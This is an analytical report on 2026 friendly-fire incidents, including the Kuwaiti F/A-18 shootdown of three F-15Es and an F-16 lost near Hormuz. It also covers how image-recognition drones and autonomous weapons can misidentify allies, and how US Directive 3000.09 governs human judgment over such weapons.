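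Early rumours blamed a ground-based missile battery, perhaps a Patriot. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three jets, citing three people familiar with initial reports. One US official told the newspaper that the pilot had launched three missiles, and another said the incident happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that sources also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired. Some of these sources may also have spoken to the Journal. The reports are compatible with Central Command's statement, since a country's air defences can include its fighters, but Central Command declined to comment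 on them.

Videos of the incident support the reports. In one, a fairly small explosion hits an F-15E that is flying straight and level. The Aviationist thinks this points to an AIM-9 Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile with a 9.4 kg warhead. The radar-guided missiles that an F/A-18 can carry have warheads of 20 to 40 kg, and an F-15E's sensors would have warned the crew of one. The sensors give no warning of a heat-seeking missile, so the crew would have had no reason to dodge. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three ... Strike Eagles* (2026) adds that the survival of all six crew suggests small warheads and shots from behind. A later video, which nobody has authenticated, seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E in a clear sky. This evidence makes a fighter much more likely than a Patriot, but it does not prove that one pilot fired all three missiles.

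The third account comes from Iranian state television, which on 17 June interviewed three men, their faces obscured, who said they had flown two F-5 fighters to bomb Camp Buehring, a US Army base in northern Kuwait. They said they had stayed below 50 feet and kept radio silence, and that their raid had so confused the Kuwaitis that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports the interview and also calls the story of the single F/A-18 uncorroborated.

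Iranian aircraft probably added to the confusion, since Central Command listed them among the attackers. But the F-5 pilots could not have known why a Kuwaiti pilot fired. They placed their raid on the second day of the war, which in Kuwait was 1 March, the day before the shootdown. The dates match only in US time. The pilots also said they had seen helicopters explode at the camp. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 aircraft reported lost or damaged by early October, but no helicopters at the camp. This is only modest evidence against the pilots' claim, because the list depends on what officials and journalists have disclosed.

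### What nobody has explained

The F/A-18 and the F-15E both carry IFF equipment, which automatically queries aircraft that the fighter's radar detects. Nobody has said publicly whether the Kuwaiti jet sent a query, which mode it used or whether the F-15Es replied. If it received no reply from any of the three F-15Es, a single cause is the most likely explanation, such as mismatched codes or, as on the *Gettysburg*, a fault in the shooter's equipment. Even then, standard procedure in Western air forces is to identify an aircraft by eye before firing if other methods fail, according to The Aviationist.

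It is also unclear what information others could have given the Kuwaiti pilot. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E* (2026) considers it unlikely that the aircraft were all connected through Link 16, but this is a guess. Kuwait's air defenders should have known which allies were flying from a daily schedule and agreed routes, and allied aircraft have flown over Kuwait for decades. The article suggests that coordination is always poorer in the first days of a war. It is also uncertain where the F-15Es were heading. The article assumes that they were returning to base, while the Iranian pilots said the F-15Es were on their way to Iran.

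The Kuwaiti pilot apparently made the same mistake three times. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026), a former F/A-18 pilot described the steps for firing a Sidewinder: the pilot selects the missile, the radar forms a track and points the missile at it, the display shows a cue to shoot, and the pilot presses the trigger. The former pilot could imagine an accidental launch hitting a friendly jet once, but not three times. He thought a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot might have "seen what he wanted to see", but he found even that hard to believe.

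The three shots may, however, have come from a single error. If a pilot misidentified one aircraft in 100, for example, the chance of getting all three F-15Es wrong would be one in a million if the pilot judged each separately, but one in 100 if the pilot judged them once as a group and then fired at each. In 1994, two F-15 pilots destroyed two helicopters because of one misidentification.

This makes it less surprising that the pilot repeated the mistake, but the mistake itself is still surprising. Newdick suggests that the pilot may have taken the jets for Iranian MiG-29s, which also have two engines and twin tails. But the pilot could have looked again before each shot, and recognising the jets as F-15s would have been enough to rule out Iran, which has none. The American crews may not have realised they were in danger. Kuwaiti fighters were hunting drones in the area, so a Kuwaiti radar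 pointed at an F-15E would not necessarily have alarmed its crew.

Neither Newdick nor The Aviationist could rule out a deliberate attack, but they had no evidence of a motive. Both governments have described the shootdown as friendly fire.

Neither government appears to have published an investigation by early December 2026. In October, the Congressional Research Service still cited only Central Command's March statement for the cause of the F-15E losses. The US Army has investigated an Iranian drone strike that killed six soldiers in Kuwait, and its heavily redacted report is nearly 400 pages long, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026). The soldiers' families have criticised the Army over the strike. Nobody died in the F-15Es, so there may be less pressure to explain their loss. Much of the evidence also presumably belongs to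 Kuwait.

### Whether AI was involved

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected it to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over weapons that could kill without human input. The essay mentioned the report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible but said the general consensus was that a Patriot was.

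The public evidence now points to a crewed fighter. The jet's radar and missile are partly automated, but the pilot chooses the weapon and presses the trigger. No public evidence suggests that AI selected the targets. A Patriot would have been a better example of the dangers of automation, although the Patriot software that misclassified the Tornado in 2003 applied fixed criteria and was not the kind of AI at issue in the Anthropic dispute. The essay concedes that the cause might have been software, human error or both, so the incident is too uncertain a basis for a warning about AI.

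Software could still have contributed. If a ground system wrongly labelled the F-15Es and a controller passed that label to the pilot, the pilot might have acted on a software error, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. An investigation could show whether this happened by publishing the radio calls and the tracks on the controllers' screens.

The essay argues more convincingly that the United States had many opportunities to build in safeguards, because it had supplied Kuwait's F/A-18s and Patriots, along with training. But buying American weapons does not by itself give an ally current IFF codes, a place on the data link or the day's flight schedule.

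### When drones, missiles and aircraft attack together

If an enemy sends only ballistic missiles, defenders can assume that anything that flies like an aircraft is friendly or neutral. This was nearly the case in Iraq in 2003, when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. Defenders in the Gulf in 2026 could not assume this. Newdick reports that in that same week, a Qatari F-15QA shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers on their way to attack Al Udeid air base.

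A mixed raid also makes it harder to interpret an aircraft's failure to answer IFF. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 friendly jets are flying and that one transponder in 20 fails to reply, while the enemy attacks with 40 drones and two jets. Three friends and 42 enemies will be silent:

42 ÷ (42 + 3) = 0.93

So 93 percent of silent tracks are hostile. But if the defender considers only those that fly like jets, three are friendly and two hostile:

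2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.40

A silent jet is therefore more likely to be a friend, even though nearly everything silent in the sky is an enemy. A defender who has spent an hour correctly treating silent tracks as hostile may treat the next silent jet the same way. Sorting tracks by type before judging them avoids this error, but it takes time and reliable data. A cruise missile can fly at the speed of a jet, and on radar a slow drone can look like a helicopter or an ally's drone.

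Friendly fighters also become harder to recognise when they hunt drones. They leave their planned routes, fly low and turn suddenly, often near the places the enemy is attacking. Because they fly close to hostile aircraft, their tracks are more likely to merge or swap identities with hostile ones.

According to TWZ, one of the drones that entered Kuwaiti airspace around the time of the shootdown hit a base and killed six Americans. Defenders who have just seen or heard of such a strike will probably need less evidence that an aircraft is hostile before they fire.

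These pressures may explain why a Kuwaiti pilot was ready to shoot, but they do not explain well why the pilot misidentified the jets. A pilot close enough to see an F-15E would be unlikely to mistake it for a small drone. The raid explains the error only if the pilot also expected crewed Iranian aircraft, or if somebody had already identified the jets as hostile.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

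On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman and was rescued by an uncrewed boat. US officials at first suspected an Iranian surface-to-air missile, and that suspicion could have increased the pressure on President Trump to respond with force (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*). Mistaking friendly fire for an enemy attack can therefore escalate a war, even when everyone survives.

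A semi-official Iranian news agency said Iranian air defences had hit the jet, but Iran's military blamed American friendly fire, according to i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026). The Iranian military later said its air defence data showed a missile from another F-16. Trump suggested a mechanical fault might have been responsible.

The American evidence soon suggested that Iran had not shot down the F-16. An official told reporters that US intelligence had detected no flashes on the ground that would indicate a launch. Intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking one another who had brought down the jet. It had also crashed in Omani waters, whereas Iran generally fires at aircraft that it thinks have entered its own airspace. *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz* (Hürriyet Daily News) draws these details from CNN and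 The New York Times. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Times report that investigators' leading theory was that a second F-16 had shot down the jet.

On 6 December, Central Command announced a preliminary finding that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It added that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats in a "highly dynamic operating environment". These details describe the circumstances but do not explain the incorrect targeting. The statement does not identify the other aircraft, its weapon or who approved the shot, and it does not describe the IFF checks or the shared air picture. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

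It is also unclear from the statement whether the other aircraft had a pilot. If it was an F-16, as the Times reported, it almost certainly did, and the case would resemble the losses over Kuwait more than a failure of an autonomous weapon. An important difference from Kuwait is that the two aircraft belonged to the same country and should have had compatible IFF codes and data links. Central Command said a full investigation was under way.

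### The Pentagon's new term

The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the phrase "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" as its term for "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units" (post quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*). Parnell argued that there was nothing friendly about such incidents and that troops deserved accurate terminology.

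The new definition expressly covers allies, which is useful for multinational operations. But the new term is less informative than the one it replaces. A strike on a school could also be called incorrect targeting, so a reader who does not know the definition cannot tell that the victims were on the shooter's own side.

The phrase also implies that somebody, or some weapon, chose the wrong target. That fits a pilot who fires at the wrong jet, but it poorly describes the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 if Hawley is right that the interceptor found the aircraft by chance. A new label can make incidents harder to count, as "misadventure" did during the Vietnam War. Researchers who want a complete list for 2026 will have to search for both terms.

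## Drones that choose targets by image recognition

Russia and Ukraine are both testing small attack drones that pick their own targets from camera images. Nobody approves the final choice, and some of these drones have no radio link that would let anyone stop them. Both armies already lose drones to friendly fire, but in the reported cases people made the mistakes. Attacks in which the drone itself picks a target on its own side or an ally's are so far a prediction, although there are good reasons to expect them.

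### Who picks the target

For most drones with machine vision in Ukraine, an operator picks the target, and the software then locks onto it and steers the drone through the last stage of the flight, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The lock lets the drone finish its attack if jamming cuts the radio link. If the operator has mistaken an ally's vehicle for an enemy's, the software will follow it just as reliably, so preventing fratricide still depends on the operator identifying the target correctly.

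Some newer drones apparently choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and left it to find a target there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

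There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and the Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas to receive an operator's commands. However, a drone without an antenna could still fly to fixed coordinates. The claim that the drone selected targets depends on an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, in which Ukrainian experts say they found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Reporters photographed such computers in two other wrecks and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the description of the code comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

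Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) recounts that in this mode they were to attack any target they found in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. After the test, crews flew other drones over the area and saw a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

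In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the researcher Gerald Mako places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. But Kokhanovskyy's account is at least plausible, because Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently.

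In both cases, people had separated friend from foe beforehand by choosing a place where they expected only enemies, so the software did not have to. The Zaporizhzhia drone was searching for a type of object, and the quadcopters were meant to attack whatever they found.

### Drones lost to their own side

Most documented friendly fire in Ukraine involves people shooting down or jamming their own side's drones. In 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov says crews who hunt enemy drones sometimes destroy Ukrainian ones because they have very little time to identify a target. He adds that pilots often hesitate to attack an aircraft they do not recognise, which may also let enemy drones through.

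Jamming is even less selective than shooting. In *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, Ukrainian drone operator Dimko Zhluktenko says his own side had recently jammed his unit. Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones use some of the same frequencies as Russia's Zala drones, so a jammer aimed at one can disable the other. Business Insider's *Soldiers in Ukraine panic and jam everything* quotes an operator who says frightened infantry often jam every frequency because they cannot tell whose drone is overhead.

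The only figure comes from Vladyslav Voloshyn, a Ukrainian military spokesman, who cited intercepted messages in which Russians said they shot down one in six of their own drones, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. The Russians blamed technical faults for nearly one in four losses, and broken fibre-optic cables or flat batteries for one in five. These three causes would account for about 62 percent of losses, leaving little more than a third for everything else, including Ukrainian defences. Soldiers' complaints over the radio are not a careful count, and Voloshyn had an obvious reason to publicise them.

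Russia's own records may also be unreliable. *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media citing The Moscow Times, reports that Russian soldiers pass off their own side's drones as Ukrainian to collect rewards. If this is common, official figures would count some friendly fire as successful shootdowns of enemy drones. The article attributes the shootdowns partly to poor communication, because mobile fire groups often do not know the flight paths of neighbouring units' drones. The F-15 pilots in 1994 similarly did not know the Black Hawks' flight paths.

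None of these reports describes a drone that used machine vision to target its own side's soldiers. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because few such drones have flown and, as Mako points out, an attack may leave no operator's log or video to examine. In the 2024 test, people had to infer from a later flight that the drones had killed anyone.

Friendly jamming gives both armies another reason to want autonomous drones. A drone that needs no radio link can keep flying when either side jams radio signals, but nobody can call it back. An army that used such drones would lose fewer to jamming but would risk killing more of its own soldiers.

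Defensive weapons are becoming more automated too. Ukraine is deploying AI-powered turrets that can autonomously target fibre-optic drones, according to ThreatCluster's *Ukrainian Forces Face Drone Losses from Friendly Fire*, a summary of press reports. Operators steer these drones through a cable, so the drones give off no control signal that might identify their owner. The turret would have to identify friendly drones by their appearance, their flight path or information people had entered about friendly flights.

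### How a classifier labels a vehicle

Developers train a machine-vision classifier on images they have labeled with what each one contains. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, converts the pixels of an image into a score for each label. During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the correct label and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the network classifies most of the training images correctly. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like, and it is hard to extract one from the finished network.

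Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities. If *s* is the score for one label, its probability is *e* to the power *s*, divided by the sum of the same expression for every label. Take a network with three labels that gives an image a score of 4 for "enemy tank", 2 for "friendly tank" and 0 for "truck":

*e*⁴ ÷ (*e*⁴ + *e*² + *e*⁰) = 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 7.4 + 1) ≈ 0.87

A drone with a threshold of 80 percent would attack. The three probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, whatever the image contains. This network would still classify an ally's engineering vehicle as a tank or a truck, possibly with high confidence, even if no training image showed such a vehicle. Developers can add a label for unknown objects, but the network can learn it only from the examples they thought to include.

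*Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic in Small Wars Journal, describes a hypothetical case in which an image-recognition model labels a coalition partner's Soviet-designed T-72 tank hostile with 89 percent confidence because it looks the same as the enemy T-72s in the training data. Ruzic explains that this figure measures how well the image fits the training data, not how likely the tank is to be an enemy on that day.

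An image-recognition network's confidence that a tank is hostile can be much higher than its accuracy. If 90 percent of the T-72s in the training images belonged to the enemy and nothing visible separates the two sides' tanks, the network will learn to classify every T-72 as hostile with 90 percent confidence. That is a good estimate on a battlefield with the same mix. If an ally then arrives with enough T-72s to make up half of those in the area, the network's confidence will still be 90 percent, but half of its classifications will be wrong.

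### Why allies are hard to recognise

Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet tanks and armoured vehicles, and each has captured some from the other. A classifier that recognises T-72s perfectly still cannot distinguish Russian ones from Ukrainian ones. They differ in painted markings, flags or added armour, which may be only a few pixels wide in a drone's camera image and disappear under mud or camouflage. In 1994, the six flags on each Black Hawk were too small for a passing pilot to see. Soldiers also change their markings, and an enemy can copy them.

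An ally's vehicles are also likely to be rare in the training data. Suppose one training image in 1,000 shows an ally's personnel carrier. A network that labels all of these carriers as the enemy's can still be right 99.9 percent of the time, so training will do little to correct the mistake, and the mistake will barely affect the overall score. Developers can give rare vehicles more weight in training, but they still need enough pictures of them from different angles, in different weather and with different loads.

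Air defence crews can query an aircraft by radio to check whether it is friendly, but most ground vehicles and small drones carry no transponder. If a weapon misidentifies one of them from an image, there is usually no second signal that could reveal the error.

The public accounts of the Russian and Ukrainian drones give no error rate, and it is unclear how well the quadcopters in the 2024 test chose targets compared with human pilots. Even if all ten avoided hitting friendly forces, the true error rate could be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The test is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because the drones may never have encountered friendly forces. Ruzic's figures are invented to illustrate his argument. A useful test would run the classifier on many vehicles from each ally and report how often it labeled each type hostile, rather than giving a single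 accuracy figure for all vehicles.

### One flaw in every munition

People misidentify targets too, so a classifier's mistakes alone are not a reason to reject it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) accepts that autonomous systems may do better than humans in normal conditions. He worries about how much damage a weapon could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it.

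With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person who notices one mistake can refuse the next shot. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type have the same flaw, they could all fail together and cause what Scharre calls "mass fratricide". Possible causes include hacking, software errors, enemy deception, and situations the designers did not foresee. A drone that destroys itself on impact can make the mistake only once, but an army may launch many drones with identical software.

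Take 20 munitions, each with a 1 percent chance of attacking a friend. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. The chance of three or more is only about 0.1 percent. Now let all 20 share a flaw that appears on 1 percent of missions, for instance when a particular ally's vehicles are present. The chance of any error falls to 1 percent, but when the flaw appears, all 20 munitions attack friends.

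Both cases average 0.2 mistaken attacks per mission, so an army that looks only at the average will think them equally safe. Testing may not reveal the difference either. A flaw that appears on 1 percent of missions has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 100 trials, and it will not appear at all if the trials leave out the ally whose vehicles trigger it.

Human approval is most valuable against a flaw that all the munitions share. If an operator launches one of 20 munitions and checks the result before releasing the rest, the flaw destroys one friendly vehicle instead of 20. Pausing helps much less when errors are independent, because one munition's mistake is little evidence that the next will make one. The operator also needs a way to see what the first munition hit, and the delay gives the enemy time to move.

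People can also make the same mistake as one another. The Army trained all its Patriot crews to trust the same software, and two F-15 pilots destroyed two helicopters after one misidentification. Scharre's fail-safe works only if the person can recognise the mistake, and Hawley found that Patriot supervisors often could not. Still, people vary more than copies of a program do. In April 2003, by Riggs's account, one Patriot battery held fire on a Navy F/A-18 while another unit shot down the aircraft flying with it.

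### When two drones disagree

Allies that buy different drones avoid having the same flaw in all of them, but the drones may identify the same target differently. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical case set in 2035. A surveillance drone detects what looks like a tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that circle before they strike, from different manufacturers. One identifies the object as an enemy tank. The other, with equal confidence, identifies it as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents either drone from referring the decision to a person, and their batteries are running low.

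CNAS considers several possible rules without choosing one. The munitions could trust the surveillance drone, which may have the best sensors, or call off the attack if either has doubts, or each follow its own logic. The choice makes a large difference. Assume that each munition mistakes a friend for an enemy 5 percent of the time and an enemy for a friend 10 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent:

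| Rule | Friend attacked | Enemy spared |
|---|---|---|
| One munition decides alone | 5% | 10% |
| Both must agree to attack | 0.25% | 19% |
| Either may attack | 9.75% | 1% |

The last row applies if there is no rule and each munition acts on its own classification. Sending a second munition then almost doubles the danger to a friend. Requiring both munitions to agree makes the pair 20 times safer for friends than a single munition, but the pair fails to attack nearly twice as many enemies. As with the two Patriot batteries near Karbala, requiring agreement between munitions with the same software would add little protection. Disagreement between allied systems can therefore be a useful warning, if their owners have decided in advance how the systems should respond to it.

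That decision is harder than agreeing on a message format. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon explore "behavioral standards", the machine equivalent of the procedures that human operators learn, so that different systems automatically coordinate their movements and fire. It also recommends common simulation tools, so that developers can find conflicts before the weapons are used together in the field. This advice is for the US armed services, which all answer to one department. Allied governments would have to negotiate the same rules with each other, and an ally that fears losing a tank battle may choose a different row of the table from one that fears losing its own soldiers.

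### A border agency's drone in Texas

In late February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a small US government drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border, because one agency had not told another that the drone was flying. In *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, Altman and Newdick (2026) report that US officials confirmed to them that the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). They date the incident to Wednesday 25 February, while the Associated Press reporters Funk and Toropin (2026), in *‘Our heads are exploding’*, give the following day. The agencies' joint statement did not admit a mistake and described the drone as "seemingly threatening" and inside military airspace.

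CBP had launched the drone without notifying the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Weeks earlier, CBP staff had fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at an object that turned out to be Mylar balloons. Military officials say that more than 1,000 drones a month cross the border illegally, so soldiers there had good reason to expect a hostile one. No published account suggests that software chose the target. The case resembles the *Hessen*'s attack on the American Reaper, except that this error happened without any secrecy between allies. Advance notice of the flight would probably have prevented it.

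In March, officials tested an automatic shut-off on the Army's laser at White Sands in New Mexico. They flew aircraft behind simulated targets, and the system did not fire when it detected the aircraft's signals. It also shut down once unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had detected an airliner miles away, approaching Albuquerque. The Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airspace, concluded in April that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft.

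The tests are encouraging evidence that a machine can follow a "do not fire" signal more consistently than a hurried operator. They do not show that the shut-off would have saved the CBP drone, because nobody has said publicly whether that drone transmitted anything the laser could detect. *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in August the border task force fired the laser at three more drones in two days and called them hostile.

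### Beacons, boundaries and shared test data

A small beacon could identify friendly vehicles and drones, as a transponder does for aircraft. Beacon faults would be unrelated to the camera image, so the beacon would be an independent check on the classifier. If the classifier would attack half of an ally's T-72s and one beacon in 20 fails, a drone that does not attack vehicles with working beacons will attack one tank in 40. But a beacon that transmits all the time reveals the vehicle's position to the enemy. One that replies only to a coded signal is safer, but it has the same problems with keys and coverage as IFF, and the enemy may recover a drone's key from a wreck.

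Geographic limits don't require friendly forces to carry any equipment. The drone attacks only inside an area that commanders believe is free of friendly forces, as in the 2024 test. This protection depends on the commanders being right and the drone navigating accurately, and it goes out of date quickly. An allied vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers 10 km in 15 minutes, so a commander who clears an area for an hour must know about friendly units up to 40 km away. A shorter time limit reduces this distance but gives the drone less time to find a target. Geographic limits work better against targets well behind a stable front than in fighting where units from several armies are mixed together.

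Shared test data would help address misidentification in the classifier itself. Ruzic proposes that every targeting system pass tests with vehicles from NATO members, other partners and captured stocks before it enters service, including tests with damaged sensors and no communications. He concedes that such datasets are expensive and slow to build. Allies may also hesitate to share detailed images of their vehicles, because anyone who obtained the collection could use it to train a weapon against them. They could reduce that risk by giving the images to a trusted test centre, which would run each ally's software on them and return only the error rates.

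Ruzic also wants independent testers to have the power to block a system, not just advise against it. He answers the objection that this would slow armies down by arguing that a fatal attack on an ally would stop operations for much longer than a few weeks of testing. The history of Patriot partly supports him, since restrictions like those imposed after White's death were still in place 14 years later. But in a war like Ukraine's, soldiers may die because a weapon they need is still in testing.

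His last proposal is to decide in advance who may switch off a faulty AI system during operations and how units will carry on without it. If drones have no radio link, whoever has that authority can switch off only those that have not yet taken off.

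## National rules on autonomous weapons and what they require of allies

The United States regulates autonomous weapons mainly through Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing, operator training and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. It does not mention friendly or allied forces. Its closest provisions are a requirement to account for "risks to non-targets" and an instruction to write doctrine for "joint and combined operations", where "combined" means with other countries. An ally fighting beside an American autonomous weapon therefore depends on how American officials apply general rules, unless the two countries agree on more specific ones.

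It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still current. In June, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The memorandum also orders an annual review, so allies who base their own procedures on the American rules will have to keep checking for changes.

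The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but there is also some doubt about whether it still applies. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo on AI from January 2026 "apparently" removed it. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated the requirement as established policy that summer, and the president is unlikely to have ordered an update to a directive that no longer applied.

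### Which weapons need senior approval

The United States requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Whether a weapon needs these reviews depends on how the military intends to use it.

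| Intended use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks one tank and the weapon homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A person picks a particular formation of tanks and the weapon attacks tanks within it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The weapon searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| A supervised system fires by itself at incoming missiles to defend a base or a crewed ship | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

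A "particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a target that a person has selected, but a model of tank does not. This distinction makes sense for allies because an ally may drive the same model as the enemy.

The exemption in the last row appears to cover Patriot and Aegis when they fire automatically at incoming missiles. The exemption is reasonable because a large missile attack may leave no time for approval, and exempt systems must still meet the directive's rules on testing and training. But it depends on how urgent the threat is, not on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. According to Hawley, a Patriot battery was operating in this kind of automatic defence when it killed Lieutenant White in 2003.

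White's death is also relevant to how the directive treats homing missiles. A missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics to make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on. If Hawley is right, the Patriot interceptor's seeker switched on where there was no missile to intercept and found a friendly aircraft.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but the directive does not require anyone to tell allies about them.

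Software that only recommends targets may also escape the senior review, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would help in a coalition, where one country's crew may fire at a track that another country's software labelled. A House draft of the annual defence bill would take the smaller step of making the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

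### What the human-judgment rule requires

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. The vagueness is reasonable in a rule that must cover both a ship under missile attack and a drone searching a forest. But an allied tank crew cannot tell from the phrase whether anyone will look at their tank before a weapon attacks it.

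The directive's more specific requirements are easier to check. A weapon's controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take itself, and they must give clear feedback on the system's status. The first requirement addresses the confusion in Hawley's account of 2003, in which a director ordered launchers to be ready and one fired. The second addresses a failure in the *Gettysburg* shootdown, in which the watch team did not know that the ship's IFF was faulty. That shootdown happened almost two years after the 2023 text took effect, so a written requirement does not guarantee that a crew on an older system will get the warning it needs.

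### Friendly fire as an "unintended engagement"

The directive aims to minimise failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", which it defines as force that hits anyone or anything the people in charge of the weapon "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations". This clearly covers a drone that attacks an ally's tank when its operator expected it to attack an enemy's. It is less clear whether the definition covers misidentification by people. The F-15 pilots in 1994 meant to hit the two helicopters but did not mean to hit Americans. The drafters probably intended to include such cases, since they list human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. Adding a sentence that names misidentified friendly and allied forces would remove the doubt.

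Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level, which a force could do by never firing. This is realistic, because excessive caution also leads to deaths. But American officials decide what is acceptable, and the ally whose soldiers bear part of the risk may disagree.

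### One weapon beside an ally's tanks

Suppose an American battalion launches loitering munitions to search an area for T-72 tanks and attack any they find, without further approval. A neighbouring allied brigade also drives T-72s. The munitions need both senior reviews because they look for a model of tank rather than a particular formation.

The Americans are responsible for testing whether the munitions can recognise the ally's tanks. They must test in "realistic operational environments" against "adaptive adversaries", but they could arguably meet that requirement with only enemy tanks, decoys and jamming. A careful reviewer would also ask for allied tanks, because reviewers must verify that the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets. If the ally joins after the tests, the service that owns the munitions must watch for changes in the operational environment that call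 for more testing. The arrival of friendly T-72s should count as such a change, but the people who monitor the software may not hear about it unless the coalition's headquarters tells them.

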